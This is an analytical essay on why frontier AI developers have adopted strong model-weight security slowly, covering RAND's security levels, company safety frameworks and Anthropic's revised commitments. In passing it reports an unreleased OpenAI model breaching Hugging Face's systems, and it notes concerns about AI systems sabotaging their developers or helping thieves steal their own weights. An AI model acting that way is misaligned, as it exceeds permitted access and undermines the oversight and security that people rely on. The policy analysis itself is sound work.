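# Why strong protection of AI model weights has spread slowly among frontier developers

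## Model weights, who might steal them, and the RAND security levels

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what an AI model can do. A large language model has billions of them or more. A computer generates the model's answers by combining these numbers with the words of a question, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the state of the art, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers have warned that theft of their weights could be catastrophic, and several have promised some degree of protection. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any of them could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

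The usual standard for such protection comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, told SecurityWeek that "weights" is a casual term for all of a model's trainable parameters, including some that engineers would call by other names. This broader meaning is the relevant one for theft because a thief wants the whole set.

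### Where the weights are and what a thief gains

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, and a developer needs many copies. RAND distinguished five places where the weights need protection: the cluster of machines used for training, the systems where researchers work with the finished model (for instance to fine-tune it, or train it further for some purpose), the systems where staff use it inside the company, the servers that answer paying customers, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model itself. A developer that sells access through several cloud companies has working copies inside each of them, behind defences that it only partly controls.

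The developer cannot lock the weights away, because it earns money from them only while they are loaded on machines connected to the internet. Much research also needs the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for the highest level of protection, lists training, fine-tuning and the study of a model's inner workings among the tasks that require direct access.

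A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the most expensive part of making a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would need chips to run the model and would have to know its architecture, though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

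A company that serves its own model can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief could remove these and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a developer reason to be careful. It also notes that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights.

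A stolen weight file gives the thief one model, which loses value as better models appear, but not the full method for building the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, contrasts the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights with the longer-lasting advantage of stolen algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train strong models. Weights are easier to defend than these secrets because a person can memorize a training idea but not terabytes of numbers, and because most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

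A developer whose model weights were stolen would bear only part of the loss. It would lose a commercial lead, but a cyberattack or weapon built with the stolen model could harm anyone, and a government might lose a national advantage. RAND gave this as a reason not to leave protection of the weights to each company's own security team. A company that weighs only its own finances can rationally choose less protection than the public would want.

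### Attackers and ways in

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by what they can bring to a single operation, and matched a security level to each class. The table condenses RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
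| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from various professions, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

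Insiders fit awkwardly in the third row because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The fourth class has ten times the money and people of the third, but the two differ more in the kind of help available. A state service has legal cover, can intercept communications and can use infrastructure that it built for other purposes. The budgets may understate what a state can do, because one that already owns the necessary tools pays little extra to reuse them. RAND also estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run fourth-class operations more than 100 times a year, while the fifth class covers only a handful that a state ranks above everything else. An AI company could therefore face a fourth-class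 operation without being any government's first priority.

The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Fifteen, in four groups, are familiar kinds of digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, and defeating or bypassing the systems that control access. Five are specific to AI. The remaining 18 are largely outside what most people think of as cybersecurity. Seven involve physical access to equipment, five involve people (bribery and extortion, for example), three go through suppliers, and three involve eavesdropping or access to networks that are supposed to be isolated. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use or, failing that, if enough of its experts vouched for it.

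The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They judged eight to be probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. Excellent network security also does not help if a less protected copy of the weights is stored elsewhere, or if an employee with access takes a bribe. This makes weight security hard to adopt in pieces, since an attacker who is blocked on one route can try the others.

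### What the three upper levels require

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and encrypted storage. The dispute over frontier developers is about SL3 to SL5.

SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and ordinary insiders, mainly by giving attackers fewer places to start from. The developer keeps the weights in centrally managed storage and reduces the number of people with access. Those people work through a restricted software interface that makes copying difficult, and at least two people must authorise sensitive actions. The developer also runs a programme to detect insider threats and maintains two independent layers of security in case one fails.

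SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state services. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One characteristic control is an egress limit, enforced by hardware, which caps how fast data can leave the protected network. The limit works because model weights are far larger than the text answers sent to customers. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the outgoing connection carried at most one megabyte a second, copying them all would take about 23 days of continuous transfer. Another control is confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it, so that control of the surrounding machine does not expose the weights. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, and RAND warned that the level demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency"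 than those below it.

SL5 is meant to protect against the rare operation that a leading state makes its top priority. Except when they are serving users, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, under transfer rules that prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source. Physical and personnel protection should match what the United States government requires for its most sensitive classified information, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight.

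### How long it would take, and why government comes in

RAND's summary names eight urgent priorities, including centralising copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and setting up a programme against insider threats. Frontier developers had not fully implemented these measures in 2024, and RAND judged most of them feasible within about a year if a company prioritised them. Critical measures against the most capable attackers could take much longer, perhaps five years. These include completely isolated networks, new hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights, and physical limits on bandwidth.

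SL4 includes measures from both groups. RAND lists confidential computing as urgent, though harder than the other urgent measures, and places hardware limits on outgoing data with the slow work. So a developer that began in 2024 could plausibly have reached most of SL3 by 2025 but would still have been building parts of SL4 some years later. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* similarly estimated that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. RAND also called it unclear whether companies would undertake the slow work "without proactive solicitation".

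The 2024 report called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to implement it fully. One reason may be that SL5 requires staff vetting, and a private employer cannot investigate a job candidate as a government can before granting a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough. A company also cannot easily design a defence against methods that only intelligence agencies have seen, and many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

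### What the scale cannot settle

RAND's benchmarks list the measures that experts thought a system would need, at a minimum, to have a good chance of withstanding a given attacker. RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could implement every measure and still be vulnerable, or achieve the same protection by other means.

A security level is also a judgement of probability. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by whether a system can "likely" thwart an attacker, but SL5 only by whether it "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also notes that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, not a campaign, and repeated attempts raise the risk. If a hypothetical defence stops 95% of operations of a certain kind, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Leading states can mount many operations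 of the fourth class each year, so even a system correctly rated SL4 would face a real chance of theft.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, which would make SL5 futile. They disagreed in particular about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and company culture. An executive who wants to delay SL4 can therefore find qualified people who doubt the need for it, but the interviews equally support someone who thinks SL4 is too weak.

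No public auditor awards the levels. A developer may claim one, or outsiders may estimate it, so readers need to know who did the rating and what they saw. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported ratings from two unnamed people that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

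Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, written ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on, are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. They come from the company's safety framework, the policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company says it will apply. RAND bases its levels on what would stop a given attacker, whereas Anthropic based its levels on what a model can do and the protection it then needed, including safeguards against misuse by customers as well as security. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covered state-sponsored programmes only where these used broad, untargeted techniques, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states.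 ASL-3 therefore aims at roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but the matching number is a coincidence. ASL-4 is not necessarily equal to SL4, and meeting ASL-3 does not certify that a company has RAND's SL3 controls. RAND has added a third set of labels, with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues using WSL for the weight levels to separate them from a new scale for algorithmic secrets.

### How practices spread

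Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one organisation to others. The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularised its study with *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which named five traits that affect how quickly people adopt something new. Each trait is judged as the potential adopter perceives it. People adopt a practice faster when it seems better than the old one in money, prestige or convenience (relative advantage), when it fits their values and needs (compatibility), and when they can experiment with it before committing (trialability). Complexity slows adoption. The fifth trait, observability, speeds it, and *Integrating Models of Diffusion and Behavior to Predict Innovation Adoption* quotes Rogers's definition of it as results that are "visible to others".

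These traits explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates, according to a public-health article, *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*. That range comes from other kinds of innovation, and a handful of rival AI companies may behave differently, so the traits are more useful for suggesting where obstacles might lie than for forecasting adoption.

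Strong weight security lacks most of the qualities that help a practice spread. Customers and competitors cannot see when it prevents a theft. The developer pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. RAND's description of SL4 makes clear that it is complex and conflicts with the quick, open way researchers like to work. Rebuilding a data centre is also hard to do on a trial basis, although a company can test two-party approval on one team and drop it if it fails.

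Many of RAND's experts understood that organisations of all sorts had already adopted much of what the lower security levels require, and no theory of diffusion implies that expensive practices cannot spread. Yet adoption among frontier developers seems to have stalled at about the third level, even though the developers themselves describe theft by a state as a grave danger. The questions are why it stalled and whether anything short of outside compulsion would make developers go further.

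## What each developer has promised about weight security

Frontier developers make their promises about weight security in their safety frameworks, most of which are sets of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could, for example, give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer applies a stated level of protection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, eleven of which include measures to protect weights.

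METR's list does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They may protect their weights well, but by that date METR had found no framework from them that an outsider could use to check. A promise to prevent theft would matter only for models whose weights they keep private.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's main document still appears to be version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, although the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

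In this table of seven developers, "estimate" marks a RAND level that the developer did not assign itself. The estimate for OpenAI comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety policies at AI Lab Watch. The entries for xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe the policy versions that METR surveyed in December 2025, except that the attacker listed for xAI comes from a company statement quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A dash means "not rated" rather than "no promises", since METR found weight-security measures in all four of these policies.

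| Developer and version | Capability that triggers protection | Attacker named | Nearest RAND level | Force of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals, small teams, opportunistic thieves | SL3 or slightly below (estimate) | Commits Anthropic to keep its ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing scarce experts in the design of novel weapons; automating AI research | Well-resourced groups; for automated research, also teams backed by leading states | SL4 | Recommends to the whole industry |
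| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Severe added harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | "2+", between SL2 and SL3 | Recommends |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | AI progress substantially faster because of the model | "Threat actors" | SL3 | Recommends |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI | "Threat actors" | SL4 | Recommends to the whole field |
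| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "External and internal adversaries" | SL2 or slightly above (estimate) | Requires a list of controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" capability in the same areas | None | None | Requires a halt until OpenAI has set a standard |
| xAI, 2025 | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | "Motivated non-state actor" | SL3 (estimate) | xAI "may utilize" the thresholds |
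| Meta, 2025 | Unique help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | – | – | Commits Meta to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Risk rating, from low to critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | – | – | Rating informs the choice of safeguards |
| Amazon, 2025 | Critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | – | – | Commits Amazon to "appropriate safeguards" |

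Anthropic and Google DeepMind both put SL4 at the top of their scales but only recommend it. The specific protections that Anthropic and OpenAI commit to are closer to SL2 or SL3.

### Which attackers the developers plan for

Google DeepMind explains its choices most fully. It adopts the security goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND listed, so it could reach its "level 3" without implementing RAND's SL3 benchmark. Its own level, 2+, starts from RAND's SL2 and may add dedicated insider-threat teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers.

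Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for a model that could help people with few or moderate resources to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it, because they lack the skills of a serious cybercrime group. In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that a more capable attacker could steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. The objection seems right, because a criminal group with no interest in biological weapons might still sell a stolen model to someone who wants to build them.

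More surprisingly, Google DeepMind also recommends 2+ for models that greatly help with hacking, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want them. It argues that defenders could use automation too, that society would adapt after a theft, and that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. The company thus considered state attackers and still recommended a level that RAND does not expect to stop them. It does state this trade-off openly, so readers can dispute it.

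Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could stand in for the world's few leading experts on novel biological weapons, it recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan for the same model is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The recommendation is about one RAND level higher, which is the difference between defending against criminals and defending against states.

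Anthropic's recommendation for models that automate AI research also has a mismatch between its goal and its security level. Anthropic wants a developer to show that stolen weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even in the hands of a team backed by a leading state. It again equates this with about SL4. But a model that could do the work of an entire AI laboratory would be an obvious target for a top-priority state operation, which calls for SL5. Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker, which gives the recommendation some flexibility. Developers and states that accept a credible safety regime would also not have to count one another as threats. Without such a regime, SL4 looks too low for Anthropic's stated goal.

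OpenAI lists security controls but doesn't specify which attackers they must stop. For any model with "High" capability, it requires layered defences, multifactor authentication, access limited to people who need it for their jobs, monitoring of suppliers and regular outside audits. It aligns these practices with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, under which auditors check that a company has sound security procedures and follows them. Neither standard requires a company to be able to stop any particular class of attacker. An auditor could therefore confirm every control on OpenAI's list without learning whether the controls would stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

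In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. The new document is firmer on some points. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that access to models "may require additional approvals", but in 2026 it listed approval by more than one person among the existing protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, detailed logs and limits on the rate of access. OpenAI also restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs models. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3, but OpenAI still does not name a RAND level or a class of outside attacker.

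### How RAND's levels entered the frameworks

Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024, the third frontier company to do so, according to Frontier Risk's newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But it seems to have been the first of the three leading developers to attach RAND levels to a full set of dangerous capabilities. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each capability threshold, for "the field of frontier AI" and not only for itself. These recommendations ranged from about SL2 to about SL4, according to Stein-Perlman's review in AI Lab Watch the same year. The 2026 version raised the lowest recommendation to 2+ and left the highest at SL4.

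Anthropic first used its own ASL scale and later adopted RAND's terms as well. It had promised to protect its weights against states whatever other companies did, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy and made some mitigations dependent on other companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists a RAND level among those mitigations. OpenAI had not adopted RAND's scale in either of its frameworks by May 2026.

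So the highest named level spread from one leading developer to another in about a year, though both companies may have taken it from RAND. It spread as a recommendation, which takes little effort to copy. None of the three recommends SL5. The closest commitment is Anthropic's promise to fund what it calls "moonshot" security research into ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the projects. The company has committed to doing the research but has set no date by which it must use the results.

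### Why a distant trigger makes a high level cheap

A developer that promises to reach SL4 once a model has a certain capability can put off spending on SL4 until then. Suppose a company needs three years to build SL4 and expects a model to have the capability in five. It can plan to keep its promise and still spend nothing for the first two years. But if a model has the capability after only one year, the company must either start from scratch and hold the model back for three years or break its promise. A developer is most likely to rewrite its promise then, because it faces all the work of keeping it just when it has a uniquely valuable new model that it wants to use.

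RAND estimated that some of the strongest measures might take five years. Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch that a company could not just move to SL5 when it needed to, since even a rushed effort would probably take a couple of years. He did not think strong security was necessary yet in 2025, but he wanted companies to begin the slow parts of the work so that they could move to SL5 quickly later.

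The wording of a trigger affects how much warning it gives. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with substantially faster progress as a result. By the time anyone can observe this speedup, the company has presumably been using the model for a while, and the weights have been worth stealing the whole time. The company does set earlier alert thresholds, and it says its security may often exceed the recommended minimum. But it also reserves the right to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures, which is late for any that require new hardware or a new building.

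Anthropic's threshold for automated research seems further off. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The second test is demanding. If models had been improving ninefold each year, counting both added computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate would mean two years of such progress in one, or about an 81-fold improvement. The test could still give some warning, because Anthropic only has to expect the doubling. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4, but it does oblige the company to do other things, including the moonshot research, central logging of all critical AI development work and publication of a risk report reviewed by an outside expert.

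A model has already reached one of the triggers in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until the company has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Stein-Perlman thought in 2025 that the Critical thresholds for hacking and AI research sounded very high. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have crossed the hacking threshold. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

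OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, an indefinite delay to its largest planned training run and "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the trigger was reached. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal networks. However, it was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its account is about containing its own models and does not mention theft of weights. Some of the new barriers would probably hinder a thief as well, since isolated networks are harder to enter and to copy from. The episode is decent evidence that a developer will accept serious delay for security once a danger is visible, but weak evidence that the framework made OpenAI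 protect its weights against states.

### Promises that depend on competitors

All three leading developers allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful, and Google DeepMind's wording is the most permissive. The company can accept a model's security as adequate if it reaches the recommended level, or if the company judges it adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. It can also lower a recommended level if models that are already public have similar capabilities and weaker protection. The argument is that protecting one model achieves little when a thief can find an equivalent elsewhere.

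That may be true of any single decision, but the rule gives developers no reason to improve security. If every developer considered its own security adequate because it matched everyone else's, any shared level would pass, whether SL2 or SL4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, raises the related concern that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time.

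OpenAI set stricter conditions. It may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still lower its safeguards nearly to the level of a careless rival's.

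Anthropic's clauses mostly cover the opposite case, in which rivals are careful. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall protection and to delay its own models until it can. It makes a similar promise to delay if it has a clear lead. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

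The last of these clauses is a rule for spreading good practice, and neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI has an equivalent. It may do little for weight security, because each of the clauses requires strong or clear evidence about competitors, and a company's defences are mostly hidden. Stein-Perlman noted in AI Lab Watch that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is even if it wants to, so its rivals will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. A developer could reach SL4 without giving Anthropic the evidence that would trigger the promise.

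### What outside reviewers found

The SaferAI study assessed all twelve frameworks that existed in late 2025. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and an explanation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

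The "peer ceiling" is the sum of the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic. This suggests that a large part of the shortfall is not due to unsolved problems, since at least one competitor has already written down a better commitment. No company had fully committed to the practices that make up the other 46 points.

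The study's risk treatment section covers weight security along with safeguards against misuse by customers and positive evidence that a model is safe, so its median score of 21% and peer ceiling of 54% don't measure weight security alone. But the study's more general criticisms apply directly to weight security. Companies, including OpenAI for Critical models, tended to promise to develop protective measures instead of specifying them in advance. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least tell the board whether the company had built the promised controls.

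These scores are based on companies' written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a company's practice may differ from its text, that the scoring required judgement, and that the criteria test whether a commitment is present more than whether it is good. A company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

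In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman argued that plans for SL3 or SL4 were far too weak for AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research. He reasoned that if someone could steal such a system immediately, its developer could not slow down for safety without the thief overtaking it. He also doubted that the companies would carry out even these plans. He found no details in Google DeepMind's framework that would make its levels credible, and he thought OpenAI's controls were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the company was meeting them. In AI Lab Watch, he also called xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated non-state thief "very implausible" and noted that xAI had offered no justification.

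He was also suspicious of Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop. The change came just before the company first had to meet the standard, and he presumed that it could not have met the old version. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level of capability was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. These arguments explain why Anthropic might care less about insiders, but not why it didn't exclude them earlier. Stein-Perlman pointed out that outsiders can often hack an insider's account, so the exception may also cover many attackers outside the company.

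Anthropic has a better answer on the lack of detail. In October 2024 it published a fairly long, non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls. These included giving staff only temporary access to weights, requiring more than one person to approve that access, and planting fake weight files that would reveal an intruder. But Anthropic now considers fixed lists too rigid for future models, and prefers to state which attackers a developer should be able to stop and leave the method open. RAND's caution about its own benchmarks supports this view. But leaving the method open makes the promise harder to check, because whether a system would stop an attack by a state is a matter of expert opinion, while anyone can see whether two people must approve access.

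Stein-Perlman asked developers to say publicly what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. He did not want any company to adopt SL5 alone, because that would slow it down while less careful rivals continued. Anthropic's 2026 layout, which puts its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, comes close to what he asked for, and Google DeepMind similarly presents its levels as the minimum the whole field should apply. Both stop at SL4, one level below what he thinks such models need.

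## How Anthropic's promise to resist state attackers became a recommendation

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and by 2025 it planned to require defence against theft by states as one of those safeguards. In February 2026 it made that defence a recommendation for the whole industry instead. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had promised as much, so Anthropic's reasons for backing away are useful evidence on why strong weight security has not spread.

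### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. For ASL-3 it committed to security that non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat and that states could not defeat "without significant expense". It consulted the team that wrote the RAND report, which had not yet come out, when drawing up the measures.

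Anthropic also sketched ASL-4, at which theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees and the model itself helped the thieves. The possible measures included rooms built to intelligence-agency standards, software protection fit for top-secret information, and confidential computing. Anthropic expected these measures to need new research and several years of planning. Much of this resembles RAND's SL5 more than SL4. But Anthropic called the sketch a guess, and it firmly promised only to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

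The pledge to pause gave the promise its force. If Anthropic could not meet the security requirements for a more capable model, it would stop scaling up or delay the release, and manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the UK government, describes this pledge as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic also ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

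### A clearer promise with a way out

GovAI points out that Anthropic widened that exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. A footnote now allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. From then on, all its commitments depended in principle on what rivals did, although many readers still treated the pause as unconditional.

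By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had also dropped protection against targeted state attacks from ASL-3, reasoning that models at that level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That protection was left to ASL-4, which Anthropic said "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic required at least ASL-4 for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, and thought such a model might need a higher standard. It also wrote that the safeguards in its policy were achievable with enough investment and planning.

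However, Anthropic never specified what ASL-4 security would consist of. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it. Two months later it put ASL-3 into effect while planning to explain ASL-4 "in a future update". Engineers who wanted to start the years of preparation had only a description of the attacker to work from.

### The insiders left out in May 2025

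Version 2.2 also changed which insiders ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 it extended the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. ASL-3 therefore still covered a recruiter who tried to break into the servers running Claude, but not an engineer who maintained them. The engineer is much harder to guard against and is the person a thief would most want help from. RAND's SL3 is meant to reduce the risk from employees in general, so the change probably left ASL-3 weaker than SL3 against insiders.

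Besides its argument about biological weapons, Anthropic gave a reason that applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. It said the main danger from these models was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights. That is a fair reason to worry about sabotage, but a rival laboratory would presumably still want to steal a model that can do AI research. On its website, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

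Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the standard before any released model needed it, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under it. Anthropic had expected the security part to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. In 2026, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had proved feasible to implement alone and at reasonable cost to its operations. The policy did lead the company to build new protections, though it built less than it had first promised.

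### Whether cloud companies count as insiders

The new definition was soon central to an argument about cloud providers. In a forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic's weights could be no safer than the companies hosting them. ASL-3 was supposed to resist "corporate espionage teams", and Habryka took these to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies ran Claude, apparently in data centres without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds.

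Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff could walk up to the machines and alter the access logs. They could also redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. It is very difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access from reading a computer's memory. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think the choice was especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

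Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the scenario had been out of scope since the May change. He thought "insider" naturally covered people outside the company with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft.

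Habryka answered that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas the readers he had asked assumed it excluded 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But, as Habryka pointed out, Anthropic's definition refers to access to *systems that process* the weights. A cloud company's staff could have that access without permission to touch the weights themselves.

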